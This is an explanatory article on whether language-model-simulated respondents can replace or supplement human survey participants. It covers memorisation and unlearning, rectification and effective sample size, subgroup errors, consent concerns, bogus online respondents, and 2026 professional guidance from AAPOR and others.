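A model may give uniform answers because it remembers the published result. Towards Data Science's *Can LLMs Replace Survey Respondents?* (2026) describes an experiment by Dalloul and Pfeifer on how much inflation Americans expected in 2020. Llama 3 matched the median answer of about 3 percent in a survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. But 95 percent of its answers fell within a range of two percentage points, while people's answers ran from about −25 to 27 percent. Telling the model to ignore anything after a certain date, or not to look up statistics, didn't help.

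Dalloul and Pfeifer then used *unlearning*, which is further training that makes a model worse at predicting chosen material. They applied it to official inflation figures and the published averages of two surveys.

| | Answers equal to the most common one | Answers more than 3 points away from it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 92% | 0% |
| After unlearning by gradient ascent | 24% | 43% |
| After unlearning by preference optimisation | 37% | 43% |
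| People | not given | 44% |

Both methods restored the share of distant answers almost exactly. This fits the theory that memory caused the uniformity but doesn't prove it, because the same training also rewarded the models for predicting data from individual survey respondents, which could have taught them how much people vary. To separate the two explanations, the researchers would need to train a version on the survey data without the forgetting.

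Dalloul and Pfeifer also repeated an experiment that gave people information about inflation. Expectations from the original model and the preference-optimisation version changed by about the same amount whatever the information. Only the gradient-ascent version responded differently to different information. In its largest subgroup, the four messages about monetary policy lowered expectations, as they had in people.

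This study did check results by education and income, and unlearning failed to reproduce the human pattern across those groups. The gradient-ascent version came close to the human average and spread, but unlike the human data, it showed the highest inflation expectations among people with college degrees and people in the top third of incomes. An economist using it to identify which households expected the most inflation would have picked the wrong ones.

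## Combining simulated and human answers, and the rules for doing so

A simulation's errors change from one question to the next, so a researcher who wants to correct them has to ask some real people each new question. The simulation then supplements a human survey, and its value depends on how many interviews it saves.

### Resemblance and correction

*This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways of defending a result that comes partly from a language model. *Heuristic validation* means showing that simulated answers resemble human ones in one study, then relying on simulated answers alone in a similar study. *Statistical calibration* means collecting some human answers in the new study and using them to remove the simulation's error, under assumptions the researcher states.

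Most research on simulated participants uses heuristic validation, in which researchers check whether simulated results resemble human ones. They may check whether simulated effects have the right sign, whether judges can tell simulated texts from human ones, or whether an expert finds the results believable. Better prompts and fine-tuning can increase the resemblance, but they don't show how large the error will be on a question nobody has asked yet. Of 53 studies that Anthis and colleagues collected, only one compared models' predictions with people's on new scenarios.

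Simulated answers can be close to human answers and still lead to a wrong conclusion. Suppose Democrats would give a charity $50 on average and Republicans $40. A model that predicts $53 and $37 is off by only $3 for each party, but it overestimates the difference between them as $16 instead of $10. Hullman and colleagues cite a demonstration by Egami and colleagues in which a model labelled 90 percent of cases correctly, but a regression that used those labels was off by about 30 percent. Its 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40 percent of the time.

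A researcher could rule this out only by showing that the model's errors are unrelated to party and to everything else in the analysis. That requires human answers from the new study, and a researcher with enough of those would have little need for the simulation.

Hullman and colleagues accept heuristic validation for exploration but not for a *confirmatory* claim, in which a researcher tests a hypothesis stated in advance and readers expect a known error rate. Calibration can support such a claim if its assumptions hold. The human participants must come from the same population as the simulated sample, or the researcher must be able to weight their answers to match it. The model must not have learned from the human answers used to correct it, and there must be enough of those answers to estimate its error reliably.

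This seems the right boundary because critics can check a stated assumption, for example by pointing out that everyone asked was a student. They have much less to check when a researcher argues that a simulation should do well on this year's questions because it did well on last year's.

### How rectification works

The simplest form of calibration is rectification, in which the researcher simulates a large sample, asks a smaller number of real people the same question, and also simulates those same people:

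corrected estimate = simulated average for the large sample + (human average − simulated average for the people asked)

Suppose 60 percent of the large simulated sample supports a policy. The researcher also asks 200 people, and 50 percent of them support it. The model predicted 58 percent for the same 200 people, so it overestimated support by 8 points. The corrected estimate is therefore 60 + (50 − 58) = 52 percent.

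The estimate can also be written as 50 + (60 − 58), so the simulation adds 2 points to the human result. The model predicts slightly less support among these 200 people than in the whole population, which suggests that the sample happens to include too many people of the kind who oppose the policy. The model's general overstatement of support cancels out because it appears in both simulated averages. If every simulated figure were 20 points higher, the corrected estimate would still be 52.

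The correction is right on average even when the model is poor, but a poor model makes it less precise. Predictions that miss in both directions for individual people add noise to the 2-point adjustment. Researchers can limit this by giving the adjustment a weight, λ:

corrected estimate = human average + λ × (simulated average for the large sample − simulated average for the people asked)

With a weight of 0, the simulation has no effect on the estimate, and a weight of 1 gives the 52 percent above. When the simulated sample is very large, the weight that gives the most precise estimate is *r* times the standard deviation of the human answers, divided by that of the simulated answers, where *r* is the correlation across people between real and simulated answers. If *r* is 0.20 and both sets of answers have the same standard deviation, the best weight is 0.20 and the estimate is 50.4 percent.

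### How many interviews a simulation saves

With the best weight, the simulation accounts for a share *r*² of the variation in people's answers, and only the rest contributes to sampling error. The *effective sample size* is the number of people who would give an equally precise result without any simulation. For *n* human participants, it is *n*/(1 − *r*²). The table shows the effective sample size for 200 people, again assuming equally spread answers and a very large simulated sample.

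| Correlation between real and simulated answers | Effective sample with the best weight | Effective sample with a weight of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 208 | 125 |
| 0.35 | 228 | 154 |
| 0.60 | 312 | 250 |

Peng and colleagues measured an average correlation of about 0.20 for digital twins. At that level, a simulation of any size is worth eight extra interviews. When the correlation is below 0.50, using the full correction without choosing a weight is worse than discarding the simulation.

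Applications to real data have produced similarly modest gains. Hullman and colleagues describe a study by Broska and colleagues that added 100,000 simulated decisions about moral dilemmas to 10,000 human ones. The effective sample size rose to at most 11,275, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35.

Krsteski and colleagues tested rectification with 100 human answers to each of three questions, about diet, living standards and the Supreme Court. The uncorrected simulations were off by 35 to 86 percent on average, depending on the method. Correction with the best weight reduced the average error to between 3 and 5 percent. Most of the improvement came from the human answers. The simulated answers had average weights of only 0.15, 0.30 and 0.05, so the corrected estimates stayed close to the plain human averages.

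The effective sample grew by 1 to 7 percent on average, and by 14 percent in the best case. With a weight of 1, it shrank by about a third or more. A researcher also has to estimate the best weight from the same few human answers, which reduces precision when the correlation is low.

These were small models, and better ones should raise the correlation. If people's answers to a question have a correlation of 0.7 with their own answers a few weeks later, a model that predicted everyone's stable opinion exactly would have a correlation of about 0.84 (the square root of 0.7) with their answers on a particular day. 200 interviews combined with that model's predictions would be as informative as 667 interviews alone. No published test of rectification described here comes close to that.

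Hullman and colleagues ask whether researchers who have collected enough human answers to estimate the error would be just as satisfied using those answers alone. For a poll of 200 people they probably would, since eight more interviews cost little. Combining them with simulated answers makes more sense when each participant is expensive or in very large studies, where a gain of 13 percent replaces more than a thousand participants.

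### Why each group needs its own correction

Correcting the overall result can make the result for one group less accurate. In an invented example, a model overstates support for a policy by 12 points among the better-off four-fifths of the population and understates it by 8 points among the poorest fifth. The overall estimate is 8 points too high (0.8 × 12 − 0.2 × 8), so the researcher subtracts 8 points from everyone, which leaves the estimate for the poorest fifth 16 points too low.

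| Error in estimated support | Before the correction | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Better-off four-fifths | +12 points | +4 points |
| Poorest fifth | −8 points | −16 points |
| Everyone | +8 points | 0 |

The overall estimate is now perfect, and the error for the poorest fifth has doubled.

Krsteski and colleagues found a milder version of this when they applied a single correction to simulated reports of what people had eaten. The error fell in six of the seven groups, including Black participants (from 5.8 to 3.5 percent) and households earning $35,000 to $44,999 (from 8.3 to 4.3 percent). It rose for women, from 4.6 to 7.3 percent. They warn that when the human sample includes few members of a minority, correction can pull the minority's results towards the majority's pattern.

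Researchers can solve this by estimating the correction separately within each group, using human answers from its members. In a sample of 200, the poorest fifth would be 40 people, and their average answer to an evenly divided question would have a margin of error of 15.5 points. Rectification would reduce that margin to 15.2 points if the correlation between simulated and human answers were 0.20, and to 12.4 points if it were 0.60. A 5-point margin would require about 384 people from the group without simulation, 369 with the weaker simulation and 246 with the stronger one.

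How much rectification helps with estimates for a group depends on the correlation between simulated and human answers within that group, which may be lower than the correlation in the whole sample. If Democrats and Republicans disagree about a policy, a model that uses only party affiliation will predict answers fairly well across all Americans, but it won't predict how Black Democrats differ from one another. If the model gives every member of the group the same answer, the adjustment is exactly zero and the researcher is left with the human answers alone. Flattening therefore limits the usefulness of rectification for the groups that are flattened most.

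### Training the model or correcting it

A researcher with a fixed number of human answers could use some to fine-tune the model and the rest to correct its predictions. The same answers can't serve both purposes, because the model will predict the answers it was trained on unusually well, so its error on them would be smaller than its error on everyone else's.

Krsteski and colleagues tried several ways of dividing 1,000 answers to the diet question. The estimate was most accurate when they used 200 for fine-tuning and 800 for rectification.

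| Answers used for fine-tuning | Average error of the corrected estimate | Gain in effective sample |
|---|---|---|
| 200 or fewer | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| About 400 | 1.9% | 0.6% |
| 600 or more | 3.0% | 1.2% |

Fine-tuning on more human answers made the model more useful (last column) but left fewer answers for measuring its remaining error. Krsteski and colleagues present the exact proportions as a rough guide because they come from one dataset.

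The gains in the table must be relative to the answers left for rectification, because a gain of a few percent could not make 200 people as informative as 1,000. The 800 answers left after training on 200 were therefore about as informative as 802, and averaging all 1,000 would have been more precise than any of the splits. To make up for the 200 answers used for training, the fine-tuned model would have needed a correlation of at least 0.45 with people's answers.

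That calculation is for a single question. A researcher with fifty questions could reuse the fine-tuned model for all of them if its training carried over, which would make fine-tuning easier to justify. Fine-tuning is also the sensible choice for someone who wants the simulated answers themselves, for instance to try out follow-up questions, because rectification corrects an average but not the individual answers.

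### Consent and inclusion

Some objections to simulation would remain even if its answers were perfectly accurate. *The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion* (Agnew, Bergman and colleagues, 2024) examines proposals to replace human participants with language models in psychology, user research and AI development. Their proponents mostly want to save money or make their data more diverse. Agnew and colleagues argue that replacement conflicts with the reasons for involving people, which include representing and understanding them.

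A city deciding whether to demolish a housing estate might simulate the tenants and correctly predict that 70 percent would object. But the tenants would have had no chance to explain why, to complain that the survey left out the option they wanted, or to find out that the city was considering demolition. Human participants can also refuse to take part, but people whose online posts helped train a model never had the chance to refuse to let it answer for them. Someone who gave an interview for a digital twin may not have expected the twin to answer questions about abortion five years later.

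Courtney Kennedy, Pew Research Center's vice president of methods, makes a similar point about polls in the center's *Q&A* (2026), saying that they "give the public a voice in politics". She accepts that AI may come to imitate people's answers more accurately, but still considers asking real people essential to polling. Krsteski and colleagues add that some people earn money by answering surveys and would lose that income.

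How much these objections matter depends on the study. Most surveys give participants very little power, and few people would feel excluded because a company tested a product name on a language model. The objections are much stronger when the results will influence a decision about the people being simulated. In some studies, though, leaving people out protects them. *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?* (Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour, 2026) mentions rating harmful content as a use that many people consider desirable in principle.

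### The people whom human surveys miss

Defenders of simulation can reply that human surveys leave people out too. Even a careful panel such as Pew's gets responses from only a few percent of the people it approaches, and poor people and minorities are often among the hardest to recruit. Surveys that anyone can join online are cheaper, but some of their respondents are not who they claim to be.

*No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) examined an online opt-in survey of 11,114 respondents that Pew ran in November 2024. The survey included four trap questions to which practically everyone should answer no. Ten percent of respondents said they had visited the International Space Station, and 6 percent said they used Fizzypress, a social network that Pew had invented. In all, 18 percent failed at least one of these questions.

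Respondents who described themselves as Hispanic were 22 points more likely to fail than those who described themselves as White. People who take surveys only for the reward often claim to be young or Hispanic, probably falsely in many cases, so Mercer doesn't conclude that Hispanic people are careless.

Removing the false respondents is difficult. In the full sample, 7 percent of respondents answered yes to at least 10 of 15 unrelated questions, which is one sign of a false respondent. Excluding everyone who failed a trap reduced that share to 1 percent. A commercial screening service reduced it to 2 percent but flagged nearly half the sample. Matching respondents to a national list of voters removed 64 percent of them and raised the share to 12 percent, because many genuine people had declined to give their names and addresses, while some false respondents had supplied details that matched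 a real voter. This method also excludes people who aren't registered to vote.

So the reply is correct about human surveys, and a bad human sample is a poor standard for judging a simulation. But simulation does little to make up for the people a survey misses, because simulated answers tend to be least reliable for some of the same groups, as Smith found for Black adults. In *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research*, Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues (2026) expect this to be a general pattern: the more a group costs to reach, the less accurately models simulate it. That is a judgement by experienced survey researchers, not a measurement, but it fits most of the evidence on race and income.

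Rectification doesn't solve the problem either, because it needs genuine answers from the missing group. Suppose 30 percent of Hispanic adults have used a government service, but a fifth of the supposedly Hispanic respondents are bogus and answer yes to everything. The survey estimate will be 44 percent (0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 100). Rectification would move the simulated figure towards 44 percent, even if the simulation was already right, and would produce a narrower margin of error around the wrong number.

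The same applies to people who don't respond. If the poor people who answer surveys have more free time and more trust in institutions than those who don't, a correction based on their answers will make the simulation resemble the people who answer. To represent the others, the simulation would have to reflect how they differ, and nobody could check whether it did without reaching some of them.

Simulation could help indirectly if it saved money that researchers then spent on recruitment. Rothschild and colleagues suggest using simulated answers before a survey to identify groups from which researchers should recruit more people. Pew Research Center avoids most fraud by mailing invitations to randomly chosen home addresses, and it lets people answer by telephone because some groups are reluctant to do surveys online. Recruiting this way is slow and expensive, and many people still don't reply,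 but it adds real members of the missing groups to the sample, which simulated respondents cannot do.

### Rules and positions in 2026

The most detailed professional guidance comes from a May 2026 task force report by the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the main association of American pollsters. The task force, led by Rothschild of Microsoft Research and Marlar of Gallup, considers simulated answers the riskiest of the main uses of AI in surveys, especially when they are used for more than clearly labelled tests, pilots and exploration.

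Rothschild and colleagues describe uses of simulated answers that vary in risk. A safer use is to run simulated answers through a draft questionnaire to find confusing wording or questions that the software skips by mistake. Filling in answers that people left blank is riskier, particularly for groups with few or no human respondents. Selling results that come entirely from simulation is the riskiest. Rothschild and colleagues avoid the term "synthetic sample" because no one has been sampled, and prefer "synthetic responses".

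The report recommends that researchers disclose which tasks they used AI for, how many human respondents they had, and how people checked the results. If a company followed this guidance, it could not describe a simulated poll as having 5,000 respondents without also stating that none of them was human.

These recommendations are not binding. AAPOR's executive council commissioned and accepted the report, but the opinions in it are its authors' own. The report is written for people who design surveys, not for the companies that sell simulated ones. AAPOR has set up a permanent subcommittee on AI to develop the guidance further (AAPOR, 2026).

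Other bodies also rely mainly on disclosure. In 2024, ESOMAR, an international association for market research, published 20 questions for clients to ask companies that sell AI-based research. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many medical journals follow, tells authors who use AI to collect or analyse data to describe this in their methods. A paper based entirely on simulated patients could comply with that rule, so editors and reviewers would have to decide whether the evidence was good enough.

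Several survey organisations have gone further in their own work. Pew Research Center simulates respondents only for experiments on the method. NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, hasn't rejected AI. NORC's *A Framework-Driven Approach to Responsible AI in Survey Research* calls for human oversight and for uses that suit the purpose, and its *Human Data Remain Essential in the Age of Synthetic Respondents* takes the position in its title. Verian, a research company that works on public policy, argues that simulated answers can't replace real ones in social research and could damage the democratic value of research that informs policy.

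All of these organisations interview people for a living, and the AAPOR task force included staff from Pew, NORC and Gallup. Their positions suit their interests but are also consistent with the evidence on subgroup errors, much of which comes from researchers who don't sell surveys.

### Pilots and draft questions

Nearly everyone accepts simulation for preparing a human study. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), a test of 37 models, recommends it for predicting the direction of an effect in a pilot but not for calculating how many participants to recruit. It advises using an ordinary statistical model of the answers for that calculation. It also advises against replacing a human sample with a simulated one. The best language model scored 0.81 for overall realism, about the same as a statistical model fitted to other people's answers (0.82) and below the real answers of the same people (0.89).

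*Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (Bafna, MacComas and colleagues, 2026) is the strongest test of simulation for choosing survey questions. The researchers gave GPT-4.1 the traits and answers to 258 questions of each of 1,271 people who had taken part in the 2025 round of an annual survey of Baltimore and its surrounding county. They then asked it to predict each person's answers to 22 questions planned for 2026. They published the predictions in July, before anyone had answered those questions, so the model could not have remembered the answers.

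Researchers choosing between draft questions mostly need to know how the questions compare, so Bafna and colleagues compared rankings using a rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. As a benchmark, they randomly split the 1,161 people who answered in 2026 into two halves and compared the halves.

| Questions ranked by | Simulation compared with people | One half of the people compared with the other |
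|---|---|---|
| Average answer | 0.71 | 0.98 |
| Variance of the answers | 0.31 | 0.92 |
| Difference between city and county | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Difference between Black and White residents | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| Difference between conservatives and liberals | 0.08 | 0.35 |

The simulation was good at identifying which questions would get high or low answers, while two simple statistical methods based on the 2025 survey did much worse, at about 0.2. It was also fairly good at finding the questions on which Black and White residents would differ, but poor at predicting which questions would divide people most. It failed to find the questions on which conservatives and liberals would differ, but this result is less informative because the two groups barely differed on these mostly local questions, and even the two halves of the human sample agreed little with each other.

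This is good evidence for a limited use, in a place where researchers already had hundreds of answers from each person. The measured correlation was 0.71, but with only 22 questions, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.34 to 0.90. Some predictions were also badly wrong. For example, the model predicted that 64 percent of residents had opened a window in the past day, but only 37.5 percent had.

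Researchers without an earlier survey can run cheaper checks before they trust a simulation even this far. Neumann and colleagues had models rate how harmful false claims were, answering as men, as women and as the average person. The average person's rating should fall between the men's and the women's, but only 12 of 96 combinations of model, topic and prompt met this condition for at least 80 percent of the claims on the topic. They also expected men and women to differ about abortion but not about statements such as "A circle is round", and none of the nine models met both expectations. Failing such a check is a good reason to stop, but passing is weaker evidence, because a model that swapped the men's and women's opinions would still put the average between them.

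Piloting experiments on simulated participants needs particular caution. Hullman and colleagues point out that researchers exploring a new topic often test many ideas and few are right, which makes the false alarms that Cui and colleagues measured a bigger problem. If only 10 of 100 ideas were right, about 8 of them and 64 of the 90 wrong ones would appear to work in a GPT-4 simulation, leaving 72 experiments to run on people. If those experiments had the usual false-alarm rate of 5 percent, about three of the 64 wrong ideas would still appear to work.
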